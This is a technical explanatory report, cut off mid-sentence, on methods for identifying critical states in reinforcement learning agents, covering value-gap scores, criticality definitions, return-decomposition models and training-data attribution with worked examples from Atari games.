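# Finding the critical states of reinforcement learning agents: explanation, attack and repair

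## What makes a moment in an agent's run critical?

In reinforcement learning, a critical state is a situation in which an agent's choice of action strongly affects how much reward it goes on to collect. Most states are not critical. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. When no other vehicle is nearby, it makes no difference whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to the left, but if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) point out in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that a single run can contain thousands or even millions of decisions. Nobody can review them all, so methods for finding critical states try to pick out the few that settled the result.

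### Agents, returns and values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes it as learning which action to take in which situation to maximize a numerical reward. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives the current state of the environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the next state.

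The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, is a useful running example. The state is the picture on the screen, plus enough earlier pictures to show which way the ball is moving. The actions move the agent's paddle up or down. The reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 at every other step. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points. The sequence of states, actions and rewards from one complete game is called an episode or trajectory.

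The return is the total reward over an episode, or over the part of it from some step onward. Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a point won 459 steps from now counts for about a hundredth as much as a point won immediately.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of taking each action in each state. In the agents this report covers, the policy is a neural network, so people cannot identify its critical states just by reading it.

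Rewards alone are a poor guide to which move mattered, because in Pong they are zero almost all the time. Values do better. Sutton and Barto define two of them in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of the same book:

- The state value V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s onward if the agent follows its policy π.
- The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows π afterwards.

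When the ball has just left the agent's paddle and is flying toward the opponent, moving up and moving down have nearly the same action value, because the agent has plenty of time to undo a bad move. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, one of the two moves returns it and the other loses the point, so their action values differ greatly.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the contrast with two frames from a game of Pong. At step 25, the ball was far from the paddle, and a small change to the agent's input image had no effect on the reward. At step 84, the ball was close, and a small change made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

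### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

Much of the work on explaining such agents is about which parts of the picture drove a given action, rather than which moments were critical, and it usually relies on saliency maps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring one small patch of the screen, measuring how much the policy network's output changed, and repeating this across the whole frame. The map is brighter where blurring changed the output more.

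Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up the shot, the saliency map was bright on its own paddle and almost dark everywhere else, even on the ball. After the shot, the map centered on the ball. They explain that by then neither paddle could alter the outcome. A saliency map therefore shows what influenced an action even when the action cannot affect the result.

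Saliency maps are also easy to over-interpret. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) discusses the Atari game Breakout, in which strong agents knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks.

One map was bright on the tunnel, but the bright patch did not follow when the experimenters moved the tunnel sideways. The patch is therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned to aim there.

The other kind of explanation identifies which steps of the episode drove its outcome. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this state-level explanation, as distinct from feature-level explanation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Saliency maps explain single actions, critical time steps explain a sequence, and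 a collection of critical states can summarize a policy. Feature-level and state-level explanations also combine well, since an analyst can first use a critical-state method to find the moment that mattered and then study what drove the action there.

### True criticality

"Strongly affects" is too vague to test a method against. Grushin and colleagues replace it with a quantity they call true criticality, the expected loss of return when the agent takes n random actions in a row, starting at time step t:

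$$c(t,n)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[G_t],\qquad G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, G_t is the discounted return from step t to the end of the episode, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The agent follows its own policy π in the first term and π′ in the second. π′ is the same as π except at steps t through t+n−1, where it draws each action uniformly at random. Rewards from before step t are the same in both cases, so the formula omits them.

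With |A| available actions, a random draw picks the action the policy would have chosen once in |A| draws on average, so n random actions usually amount to somewhat fewer than n mistakes. The choice of n matters a good deal. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, Grushin and colleagues found that one random action seldom reduced the agent's reward much, while 16 in a row usually did. The loss is measured in units of reward, which are points in Pong, so a person who knows the game can tell whether a loss is serious.

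For a single random action, the formula reduces to the two values from the textbook:

$$c(t,1)=V^\pi(s_t)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s_t,a)$$

This is the value of carrying on as usual minus the average value of all the actions. As an invented example, suppose an agent playing Pong has two actions, only the next point counts, and there is no discounting. If the agent returns the ball, it wins the point 95% of the time, so its expected return is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

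| Situation | Q(up) | Q(down) | Policy's action | V | c(t, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball flying away | 0.9 | 0.9 | either | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ball arriving above the paddle | 0.9 | −1 | up | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| The same, with a flawed policy | 0.9 | −1 | down | −1 | −0.95 |
| Ball already past the paddle | −1 | −1 | either | −1 | 0 |

The state in the last row is terrible but not critical, because no action can save the point. In the third row, the flawed agent is about to lose the point through its own choice, which is exactly when a supervisor would want to step in. Yet the state's true criticality is negative, because a random move would be better than the one the agent chooses. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in Beamrider, where the agent's own actions lead to its destruction, so true criticality is low just before it dies.

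Measuring the loss against an optimal policy would remove this difficulty, but finding an optimal or near-optimal policy can be intractable. Grushin and colleagues also considered replacing the agent's action with the one its policy rates worst. They decided against it because that action may not actually be the worst, in which case the measured loss would be too small.

Another candidate is the variability of the expected return across the available actions, which *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses to define criticality on a scale from 0 to 1. Grushin and colleagues object to using variance, and give a counterexample with 21 actions. In one state, the policy's action earns 100 and each of the other 20 earns −100. In another, the rewards run from −100 to 100 in steps of ten, and the policy's action again earns 100. On average, a uniformly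 random action earns about 190 less than the policy's action in the first state and 100 less in the second. But the variance is about 1,814 in the first state and 3,667 in the second, so it wrongly ranks the second as more critical.

True criticality is also too slow to estimate in live use, because each estimate takes many simulated continuations from the same moment. Most methods therefore compute a faster stand-in, called proxy criticality.

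### Three things "critical" can mean

True criticality formalizes one sense of "critical", in which the choice of action in a state has large consequences. Huang and colleagues use the word in this sense, and so does *CARL* (2025), which applies it to language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. These agents search, open and read pages, and then answer, and their choices at some steps influence the final result more than at others.

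In a second sense, a step is critical if it contributed to the result of the particular episode. Cheng and colleagues describe several methods that fit a model to recorded episodes and use it to estimate how much each step contributed to the final reward. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) presents a related method that finds critical states by masking parts of a recorded trajectory.

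A state can be critical in this sense without being critical in the first. A frame that shows the ball already past the paddle is excellent evidence that the agent will lose the point, so a model that predicts returns may give it a lot of weight, even though no action in that frame could change anything. Conversely, a last-moment save in a game that the agent loses 21–3 mattered a lot for one point but does little to explain the defeat.

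In the third sense, a moment is critical when the agent is easily pushed into a serious error. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) study a version of this in robot arms that learn by imitating expert demonstrations. Their score compares the outcome of the expert's action with the worst outcome of any slightly different action. In a task that required the robot to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, the score peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A small misalignment at that point can make the hammer fall later.

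Two measures that use action values across the whole range of actions missed this phase and peaked during contact instead. Ciftci and colleagues argue that sensitivity to arbitrary actions is not the same as vulnerability to small errors. This also applies to true criticality, since a uniformly random action can be much more extreme than the mistakes a trained robot is likely to make. Their score measures the damage from a small error, but not how easily someone could cause one. An agent may choose correctly and be hard to sway even in a state where a wrong choice would be disastrous.

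Methods for finding critical states measure different properties. Experiments that replace actions and gaps between action values mainly measure the consequences of a choice. Models of recorded episodes mainly measure how much a step contributed to the outcome, and tests with small disturbances mainly measure how vulnerable the agent is at that step. Two methods can therefore rank the steps of one episode differently without either being wrong.

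Whichever property it captures, a ranking of time steps is useful for understanding, repairing and attacking an agent. Huang and colleagues show people an agent's critical states to help them decide whether to deploy it and when to take over from it. For repair, *RICE* (2024) describes a method that finds the most important state in an episode and adds such states to the starting points for further training. Lin and colleagues attacked agents in five Atari games by disturbing their observations only at selected moments. This cut the agents' reward as much as disturbing the observations at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

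## Can critical states be read from the agent's own value estimates?

True criticality is slow to measure, but a faster estimate is often already available. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to estimate the action values Q(s, a), and use the estimates to choose the agent's actions or improve its policy. The further apart the estimates for a state are, the more the choice of action matters. The oldest methods for finding critical states therefore subtract one estimate from another to get a value gap, which can be computed without simulation.

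### Largest minus smallest

The simplest version subtracts the smallest estimate from the largest:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used this score to decide when one agent should advise another. Their teacher could give a student only a fixed amount of advice, which it saved for states where the gap passed a threshold. They took the formula from Clouse, who had used it to approximate a learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor instead computed it from the values of a fully trained teacher, and argue that this makes it a better guide to a state's importance.

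Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, built a policy summary from the same score. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, picks out short video clips while the agent plays. With the settings they used for the game Ms. Pac-Man, it works like this:

1. The agent plays a game with its own policy, and the algorithm keeps the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. At every step, the algorithm computes I(s).
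3. The state earns a clip if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if I(s) is higher than the lowest score in the summary. In the second case, the lowest-scoring clip drops out.
4. Ten steps later, the algorithm saves the 40 states in memory as the clip. A viewer sees about 30 steps of lead-up and 10 of aftermath.
5. No other state can earn a clip until 50 steps have passed, which prevents overlaps.
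6. The process repeats for 50 games.

The algorithm needs little memory because it never stores whole games, but it can miss the highest-scoring state. If a ghost closes in gradually, the algorithm saves a clip of the first state to beat the lowest score, and the most dangerous moment may fall within the 50-step wait that follows.

The five clips may also all show the same kind of event. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes step 3. It finds the state in the summary that most resembles the new one, for example by the distance between their feature vectors, and compares the new score only with that state's score. A near-duplicate can then replace only the state it resembles, so a less important but different scene can stay. In Amir and Amir's experiments, people who watched either kind of summary were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips.

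Choosing a diverse set of high-gap states still leaves out every low-gap state. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) argue that the states with the largest gaps tend to show what an agent does well. To show its limitations too, they add criteria such as how often the agent visits a state and how consistently it acts there.

### Best minus average

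Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one. They call a state critical if

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)>t$$

where t is a threshold that the user sets. This is very close to true criticality. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, then V^π(s) equals the largest Q^π(s, a), and the left-hand side is exactly c(t, 1), the expected loss from one random action. That holds only if the estimates are correct.

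True criticality and the gap between the best and average action values differ when the agent chooses badly. For the flawed Pong agent in the earlier table, true criticality was −0.95, while the gap computed from correct values is 0.95, which flags the state as critical. But an agent that picks actions by their estimated values would choose the losing move only if its estimates were wrong, so the gap computed from those estimates could not be trusted in that state.

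Huang and colleagues also give a version that needs only the policy. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if the agent has a reason to act randomly when the choice is unimportant. Ordinary training doesn't provide one, and can produce a policy that strongly prefers one action in every state, so that every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which adds α times the entropy to the reward at each step. The agent then acts less randomly only where favoring particular actions increases its reward by more than the entropy bonus it loses.

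Even so, they found the value version more reliable, because a policy can sometimes earn the bonus through a quirk of the environment. For example, if the environment clips extreme actions to a permitted range, different actions can have the same effect, so the policy looks random without really being so.

Huang and colleagues want to help a person decide when to take control from a robot. They imagine a user who knows the task and has already watched, and approved of, what the robot does in the states it treats as critical. Any state that comes up later falls into one of three cases:

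- If the user does not consider the state critical, the robot's choice does not matter to her and she can leave it alone.
- If both she and the robot's policy treat the state as critical, she has already approved what it does there and can trust it.
- If she considers the state critical but the policy does not, she should take over immediately.

The argument depends on the user being able to infer, from only a handful of examples, which other states the policy would treat as critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot to expect.

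### When the rules disagree

The choice between the two gaps can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent has four actions, and compare three invented states:

| | State A | State B | State C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action values | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, −10 |
| Largest minus smallest | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Best minus average | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Best minus second-best | 0 | 10 | 0 |

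In state A, the choice of action doesn't matter. In state B only one action is good, while in state C only one is bad, but it is very bad. C is more critical than B if we measure criticality as the highest action value minus the lowest, but less critical if we subtract the average instead.

The average gap measures how much the agent loses, on average, by acting at random. In B, a random action goes wrong three times in four and loses 10 each time, for an average loss of 7.5. In C, it goes wrong once in four and loses 20, for an average loss of 5. The full gap measures the loss from the worst action, however unlikely that action is. It is the better measure if the concern is an adversary who can choose the agent's action, while the average gap is better for random faults.

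With |A| actions, the average gap is between 1/|A| and (|A| − 1)/|A| of the full gap. States B and C are at the ends of this range, at three quarters and one quarter. With two actions, the average gap is always half the full gap, so the rules never disagree. With more actions, the range widens and the rules can disagree more. Amir and Amir warn that their score may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst ones.

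The last row of the table shows a third rule, which *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) takes from Huber and colleagues. It scores a state by the difference between the estimated values of its best and second-best actions. C scores zero because those two values are equal. A state with two equally good actions and a hundred fatal ones would also score zero.

### Paying to act

Huang and colleagues' threshold t has to be chosen. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) gives it a meaning by building it into the agent's task. It adds a lazy action, which hands the decision to a fixed default policy, and gives the agent a penalty η for every other action. The agent has to learn when acting for itself is worth the penalty.

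The answer depends on what Jacq and colleagues call the lazy gap:

$$G(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\pi}[Q(s,a)]$$

Here π̄ is the default policy, and Q includes the agent's future penalties. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best policy takes control exactly when G(s) is greater than η. If the default policy picks actions uniformly at random, the lazy gap has the same form as best minus average, with η as the threshold. They also show that η is only useful below the largest gap under the default policy's own values, because at or above that level the agent never takes control.

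Jacq and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, with a reward only at the end. As they raised η, the agent took control in fewer states, until it acted mainly to get from one room to the next and to reach the treasure. The lazy gap was high only at these steps. The difference between the largest and smallest values mostly tracked how close the agent was to the treasure, and the difference between the best and second-best values was about equally high all along the best route.

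Discounting explains why largest minus smallest behaves this way. Suppose an agent in a corridor is d steps from a reward of 1. Moving forward is worth about γ^d, and stepping back is worth about γ^(d+2) because it loses two steps. The gap is γ^d(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, that is 0.018 ten steps from the reward and 0.007 a hundred steps away, although the mistake loses two steps in both places. Best minus average has the same bias if it uses ordinary discounted values.

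In Atari games, the lazy agents took control at sensible moments. In Breakout, the agent acted just before it had to hit the ball, and in Bowling, only while preparing its throw. The lazy agents also often scored well. In Gravitar, an agent that took control less than 10% of the time scored almost as much as a standard agent. In Zaxxon, an agent that took control less than 30% of the time reached 80% of the standard score. These results are averages over only three training runs.

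The drawback is that the method requires training a new agent. It shows which decisions matter for doing the task well, but this doesn't quite explain an existing agent. A developer can get closer to an explanation by using the existing agent as the default policy, since the new agent will then tend to take control where the existing one falls short.

### When the estimates are wrong

The value gap, which is the largest action value in a state minus the smallest, depends equally on both estimates, but the estimate for the worst action tends to be less accurate. A well-trained agent rarely takes that action, so it has little experience of what follows.

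Training may not reveal errors in an agent's value estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The data cover every combination except replacement at high mileage. The survey sets that missing value ten units too high and solves for the other three. Each of the three equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so they fit the data perfectly, but they are wrong by 7.36 to 9.00 units. These errors are far larger than the true gap between keeping and replacing at high mileage, which is 0.231.

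Noise alone can also create a gap. If every action in a state is equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected difference between the largest and smallest estimates is 1.13σ with two actions and 3.64σ with 18, the size of the full Atari action set. A state may therefore score high only because its value estimates are noisy.

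Value estimates can also be wrong because the agent sees only part of the state. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyzes such an agent. Its learned value function had a curvature of 16.7 instead of the true 1.11, even though the model could have represented the true function exactly. A gap computed by looking one step ahead with such a function could be badly exaggerated.

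An agent can play well even if its estimates are poor. Grushin and colleagues studied a Pong agent that won by nearly the maximum margin, and compared true criticality with a similar gap computed from its policy network. Some situations with middling scores appeared to be more important than their scores indicated. In Beamrider, some scores were also too high, and many moments with the highest scores had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions.

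This kind of error is useful for Huang and colleagues' purpose. If a self-driving car's policy treats an empty crosswalk as critical, a passenger learns that something is wrong with the policy. But the same kind of error would only mislead an analyst who wants to know which moment lost the game.

Comparing agents is harder still, because their estimates may be on different scales. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. They also point out that two agents may each rate the other's action as a serious mistake even though the choice makes almost no difference, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right. They therefore let both agents play on for several steps and compare the states they reach.

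In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) criticize largest minus smallest for a different reason. They argue that a state with several good actions, like state C, should count as less critical. They averaged the score over whole episodes of LunarLander, a landing game, collected throughout an agent's training. The five top-ranked episodes earned an average reward of 117, and all ran to the 1,000-step limit. When they multiplied each gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps.

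This is weak evidence against using the original score to find critical states, because Clifford and colleagues tested whether it could pick out good episodes, and a bad episode can contain many critical states. Their correction does nothing about state C. The variant that addresses state C most directly multiplies the gap by how decisive the policy is, and it raised the average reward only to 121. Multiplying by closeness to the goal instead strengthens the bias that Jacq and colleagues found in the grid world.

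### Neighboring states and repeated mistakes

One step rarely changes much, so neighboring states usually get similar values and gaps. The ten highest scores in an episode may be ten consecutive frames of one event. HIGHLIGHTS handles this with its 50-step wait. Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 time steps, sorted them into ten clusters of similar states and showed the top state from each. Both methods remove duplicates, but neither identifies which frame in a run of similar ones was decisive.

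A value gap also measures the loss from only one mistake at a time. In Pong, the gap stays near zero while the ball is far away, even though a long run of wrong moves would lose the point. Grushin and colleagues note that existing scores don't account for the number of mistakes. In Beamrider, a score of 1 was low enough for a single random action to be fairly safe, but not for 16 in a row.

### Agents without action values

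Some agents have no action values. If an agent estimates only state values, Huang and colleagues suggest trying each action for one step and using the value of the state that follows, which requires a simulator or a model of the environment. Continuous actions are another obstacle, because there is no list of actions to compare. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) criticizes earlier summary methods for depending on such a list. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving simulator by dividing the steering range into 200 actions.

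If only the policy's probabilities are available, they can stand in for values. Grushin and colleagues subtract the smallest log probability from the largest, and Lin and colleagues used a similar gap in plain probabilities to time their attacks. In an ideal maximum-entropy policy, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes the entropy bonus, so the log-probability gap equals the difference between the highest and lowest Q divided by α. This relation may not hold for other policies, whose probabilities may favor an action just as strongly when the choice is worth one point as when it is worth a hundred. An analyst who has only recordings of finished episodes has neither values nor probabilities.

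## Can critical time steps be found from recorded episodes alone?

Recordings show how each episode ended, which a value gap does not take into account. With enough recordings, an analyst can train a model to predict an episode's return from its steps, then check which steps the prediction depends on. This requires no access to the agent's policy or value estimates. Saulières's survey lists only four methods that pick out the important elements of a sequence, and two of them, EDGE and the Deep State Identifier, work this way.

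The simplest such model is linear. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS* (2023), use it as a starting point:

$$\hat r=\sum_{t}\theta_t\,c(s_t)+b$$

Here r̂ is the predicted final reward, c(s_t) compresses the state at step t into a single number, and the steps with the largest weights θ_t count as the most important. Yu and colleagues point out that the model ignores the order of events and gives every episode the same weights, and that a simple compression of a complex state loses most of the information.

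### RUDDER: changes in the predicted return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) speeds up training in tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, by moving the reward to those actions. The method was not intended to explain agents.

Their model is an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At every step it predicts the return of the whole episode. A step's contribution is the change in that prediction from the previous step. Suppose a Pong agent usually wins the point but sometimes randomly moves the wrong way, and the successive predictions are 0.9, 0.9, −0.6, −1 and −1. The changes are 0, −1.5, −0.4 and 0. The wrong move gets most of the blame, and the last frame, when the ball is already past the paddle, gets none.

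In the Atari game Bowling, which gave a reward only at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

The method has to overcome a problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If the only reward comes at the end, the last state has to contain everything that determines it. A network can therefore predict the return from the last state and ignore the actions that led there. To prevent this, they give the network the differences between consecutive states and actions, so that no single input sums up the episode so far. In the Atari games, though, they also included the current frame, which may bring back part of the problem.

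Prediction errors can also create contributions where nothing happened. Consecutive LSTM predictions tend to have similar errors, which mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues still warn of spurious rewards. They add that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and they split Atari episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

A method can be useful for training without finding critical steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later method, IRCR, that spreads the return evenly over every step.

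### EDGE: a model built to be explained

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), designed their model for explanation from the start. It learns from the states, actions and final rewards of many episodes. If a game pays rewards along the way, the model uses their total. It has three parts:

1. A recurrent network turns the state and action at each step into a vector, or embedding, that also carries information about earlier steps. A small second network turns the last step's embedding into a vector for the whole episode.
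2. A Gaussian process uses these vectors to give each step t a number, F_t.
3. A linear layer predicts the final reward as the sum of w_t F_t over all steps. The weights w_t are the importance scores. If the result is a category, such as a win or a loss, each category has its own set of weights.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. In EDGE, the correlation is high for similar vectors and falls toward zero as they move apart. The model adds two processes together:

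$$F=\alpha_{\text{step}}f_{\text{step}}+\alpha_{\text{ep}}f_{\text{ep}}$$

The kernel of f_step compares the embeddings of individual steps, so f_step gives similar numbers to similar situations, even in different episodes. The kernel of f_ep compares the vectors of whole episodes, so f_ep gives similar numbers to steps from similar episodes.

All the steps in an episode share one episode vector, so f_ep has the same value at each step, and its effect on the prediction depends only on the sum of the weights. The episode kernel can improve the prediction, but only the step kernel provides evidence about how to divide the weight among the steps.

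Guo and colleagues put the linear layer at the end of EDGE so that no further network comes after its weights. Attention, an alternative, multiplies each input by a learned weight and passes the result to a prediction network. Earlier research had found that these weights may not reflect what the prediction network uses.

Fitting the Gaussian process exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every step of every episode. For 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, the matrix has 200,000 rows and 40 billion entries. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of rows, so inverting this matrix takes roughly 8 × 10^15 operations.

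Guo and colleagues avoid this with inducing points, a small set of artificial points in the embedding space. The model learns their positions and the process's values there, and infers the values at the real steps from how similar those steps are to the inducing points. The result is an approximation, but the model only has to invert a matrix with one row per inducing point, which takes about 1.25 × 10^8 operations for 500 points.

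The basic version uses the same weights for every episode of a game, so step 150 has the same importance score whatever happens there. That makes sense if episodes follow a similar course, but not if the ball is at the paddle at step 150 in one episode and in midcourt in another.

Guo and colleagues offer two ways to score the steps of a particular episode. One is to start from the steps with the highest shared weights and add the steps of that episode that correlate most strongly with them under the step kernel. The other is to replace the fixed weights with a small neural network that computes new ones for each episode. In their comparison, which used the fixed weights, EDGE had higher fidelity than the other methods.

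### Scores for a single episode

Yu and colleagues argue that EDGE's shared weights are too general for debugging a single run. Their method, AIRS, targets security and safety applications, such as a simulated self-driving car and a program that alters malware until it evades detection. A recurrent network turns each state into a vector x_t that reflects what came before. Two further networks, g and θ, then replace the compression and the fixed weights of the linear model:

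$$\hat r=\sum_t \theta(x_t)\,g(x_t)+b$$

The importance of step t is the absolute value of θ(x_t). Without a restriction, these scores would be arbitrary, because doubling θ at one step and halving g there leaves the prediction unchanged. Yu and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the model nearly linear around each episode, which stops θ from varying freely and gives similar episodes similar scores.

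AIRS also filters out steps at which the state has little correlation with the final reward across episodes. In a cryptocurrency-mining task, the rankings remained good when the filter kept between a third and two thirds of the steps. When it kept almost none, the rankings were worse than choosing at random. Yu and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough to find the critical step.

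The Deep State Identifier needs even less information. As *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* explains, it uses only video frames and returns. One network, G, predicts the return y from the frames s. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1, and these values m are the importance scores. The detector learns by minimizing

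$$\lambda_s L\big(G(s\circ m),y\big)+\lambda_r\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_v L\big(G(s\circ(1-m)),y\big)$$

where L is the prediction error, the λs set the balance between the terms, and ∘ multiplies each frame by its mask value. The first term rewards the detector for keeping the frames that G needs to predict the return. The second keeps the mask small. The third reverses the mask, and rewards the detector if G predicts badly from the frames that are left.

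One test used a grid world in which the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores averaged 88 for steps next to opening the locked door and 78 for steps next to picking up the key. Opening an ordinary door scored 81 if the agent was carrying the key and 67 if it was not, so the score reflected earlier events as well as the current frame. Ordinary steps still averaged about 54.

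The detector reached an F1 score of 80.3% against steps that people had marked as critical, and 69.0% with only the first term. F1 combines the share of the detector's choices that were right with the share of critical steps it found.

| Method | Recorded data | Importance of a step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RUDDER | States, actions and returns | Change in the predicted return |
| EDGE | States, actions and final rewards | Weight in the last layer, the same for all episodes in the basic version |
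| AIRS | States and final rewards | Size of the weight computed for that episode |
| Deep State Identifier | Video frames and returns | Mask value |

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* lists EDGE as also needing the policy's parameters, but Guo and colleagues explicitly rule out access to the policy network.

Long episodes are difficult for all of these methods. The Deep State Identifier's 10,000 Seaquest episodes averaged about 2,650 steps each and took up 706 gigabytes. In driving and malware episodes, Yu and colleagues found that a single step had no obvious influence on the final reward, so they looked for the most important stretch covering 5% of the episode. When they widened the test in the driving task to 30% of the steps, no method did better than random choice.

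The scores may also fail to carry over to a different agent. When the Deep State Identifier was trained on one Pong agent, disrupting the actions of unseen agents at the 30 states it ranked highest lowered their win rates by 31 to 40 points. Disrupting 30 random frames lowered them by more, 50 to 63 points. When the method was trained on several agents, disrupting the states it ranked highest lowered win rates by at least 76 points. AIRS needs a new model for every policy.

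### Which training episodes led to a decision?

Recordings from an agent's training raise a separate question: which of those episodes taught it to act as it does? Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, study this for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed collection of episodes. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes a given decision. Trying every possible set would take far too many training runs, so they work with groups:

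1. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar trajectories. Some clusters match recognizable behavior, such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen.
3. A further calculation sums up the whole dataset as one vector, and does the same for the dataset without each cluster.
4. For each cluster, they train a new agent on everything except that cluster, keeping all other settings the same.
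5. For the decision in question, they find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several qualify, they choose the one whose dataset vector changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster missing from its training.

The main finding is that a trajectory can influence a decision in a state it never visited. In one grid world, the method attributed an agent's move right to three trajectories, two of which were far from the agent's position.

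The results for the Atari game Seaquest are less convincing. Removing any one of the eight clusters changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states, so a changed action is weak evidence that a particular cluster mattered. The method attributed 57% of decisions to the two clusters whose removal changed the dataset vector least, and the agents trained without them had slightly higher estimated returns than the original agent. A reproducibility study by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, only partly confirmed the original claims and questioned the method's effect outside the grid world.

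The problem is harder if the agent collects its own data while it learns. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each experience changes the policy, which then produces different experiences. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that asking what would have happened without a particular record then involves two questions, which have the same answer for a fixed dataset but different answers in this setting.

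Hu and colleagues avoid the feedback by looking at one round of training at a time. To estimate whether learning from a record made the action more likely, they compare the gradient of the record's training loss with the gradient of the action's log probability. *RL-IF* (2026) extends this kind of analysis across rounds.

Such attribution scores need controls, because a high score may simply reflect a large update. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in a small language model during reinforcement learning, so that its cause was known. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without considering the behavior, did more than four times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. For driving agents, *D'BEAST* (2026) tests an update's effect more directly. It replays a fixed training log with either one update or only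 that update's penalty removed, keeping everything else the same, and compares the resulting agents.

### Predicting the return without causing it

Removing training data and retraining is an experiment, but RUDDER, EDGE, AIRS and the Deep State Identifier only fit patterns in recorded episodes. A step can predict the return without having caused it.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a Pong game that the agent lost. EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball, and they conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. That may be correct, but the agent made the decision that put it out of position before those steps.

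A small calculation shows why a good fit doesn't settle the matter. Let x₁ be +1 if the agent moves the right way and −1 if it doesn't. Let x₂ be +1 if a later frame shows the ball bouncing back and −1 if it shows the ball past the paddle. The result of the point, y, equals x₂. Now fit the model

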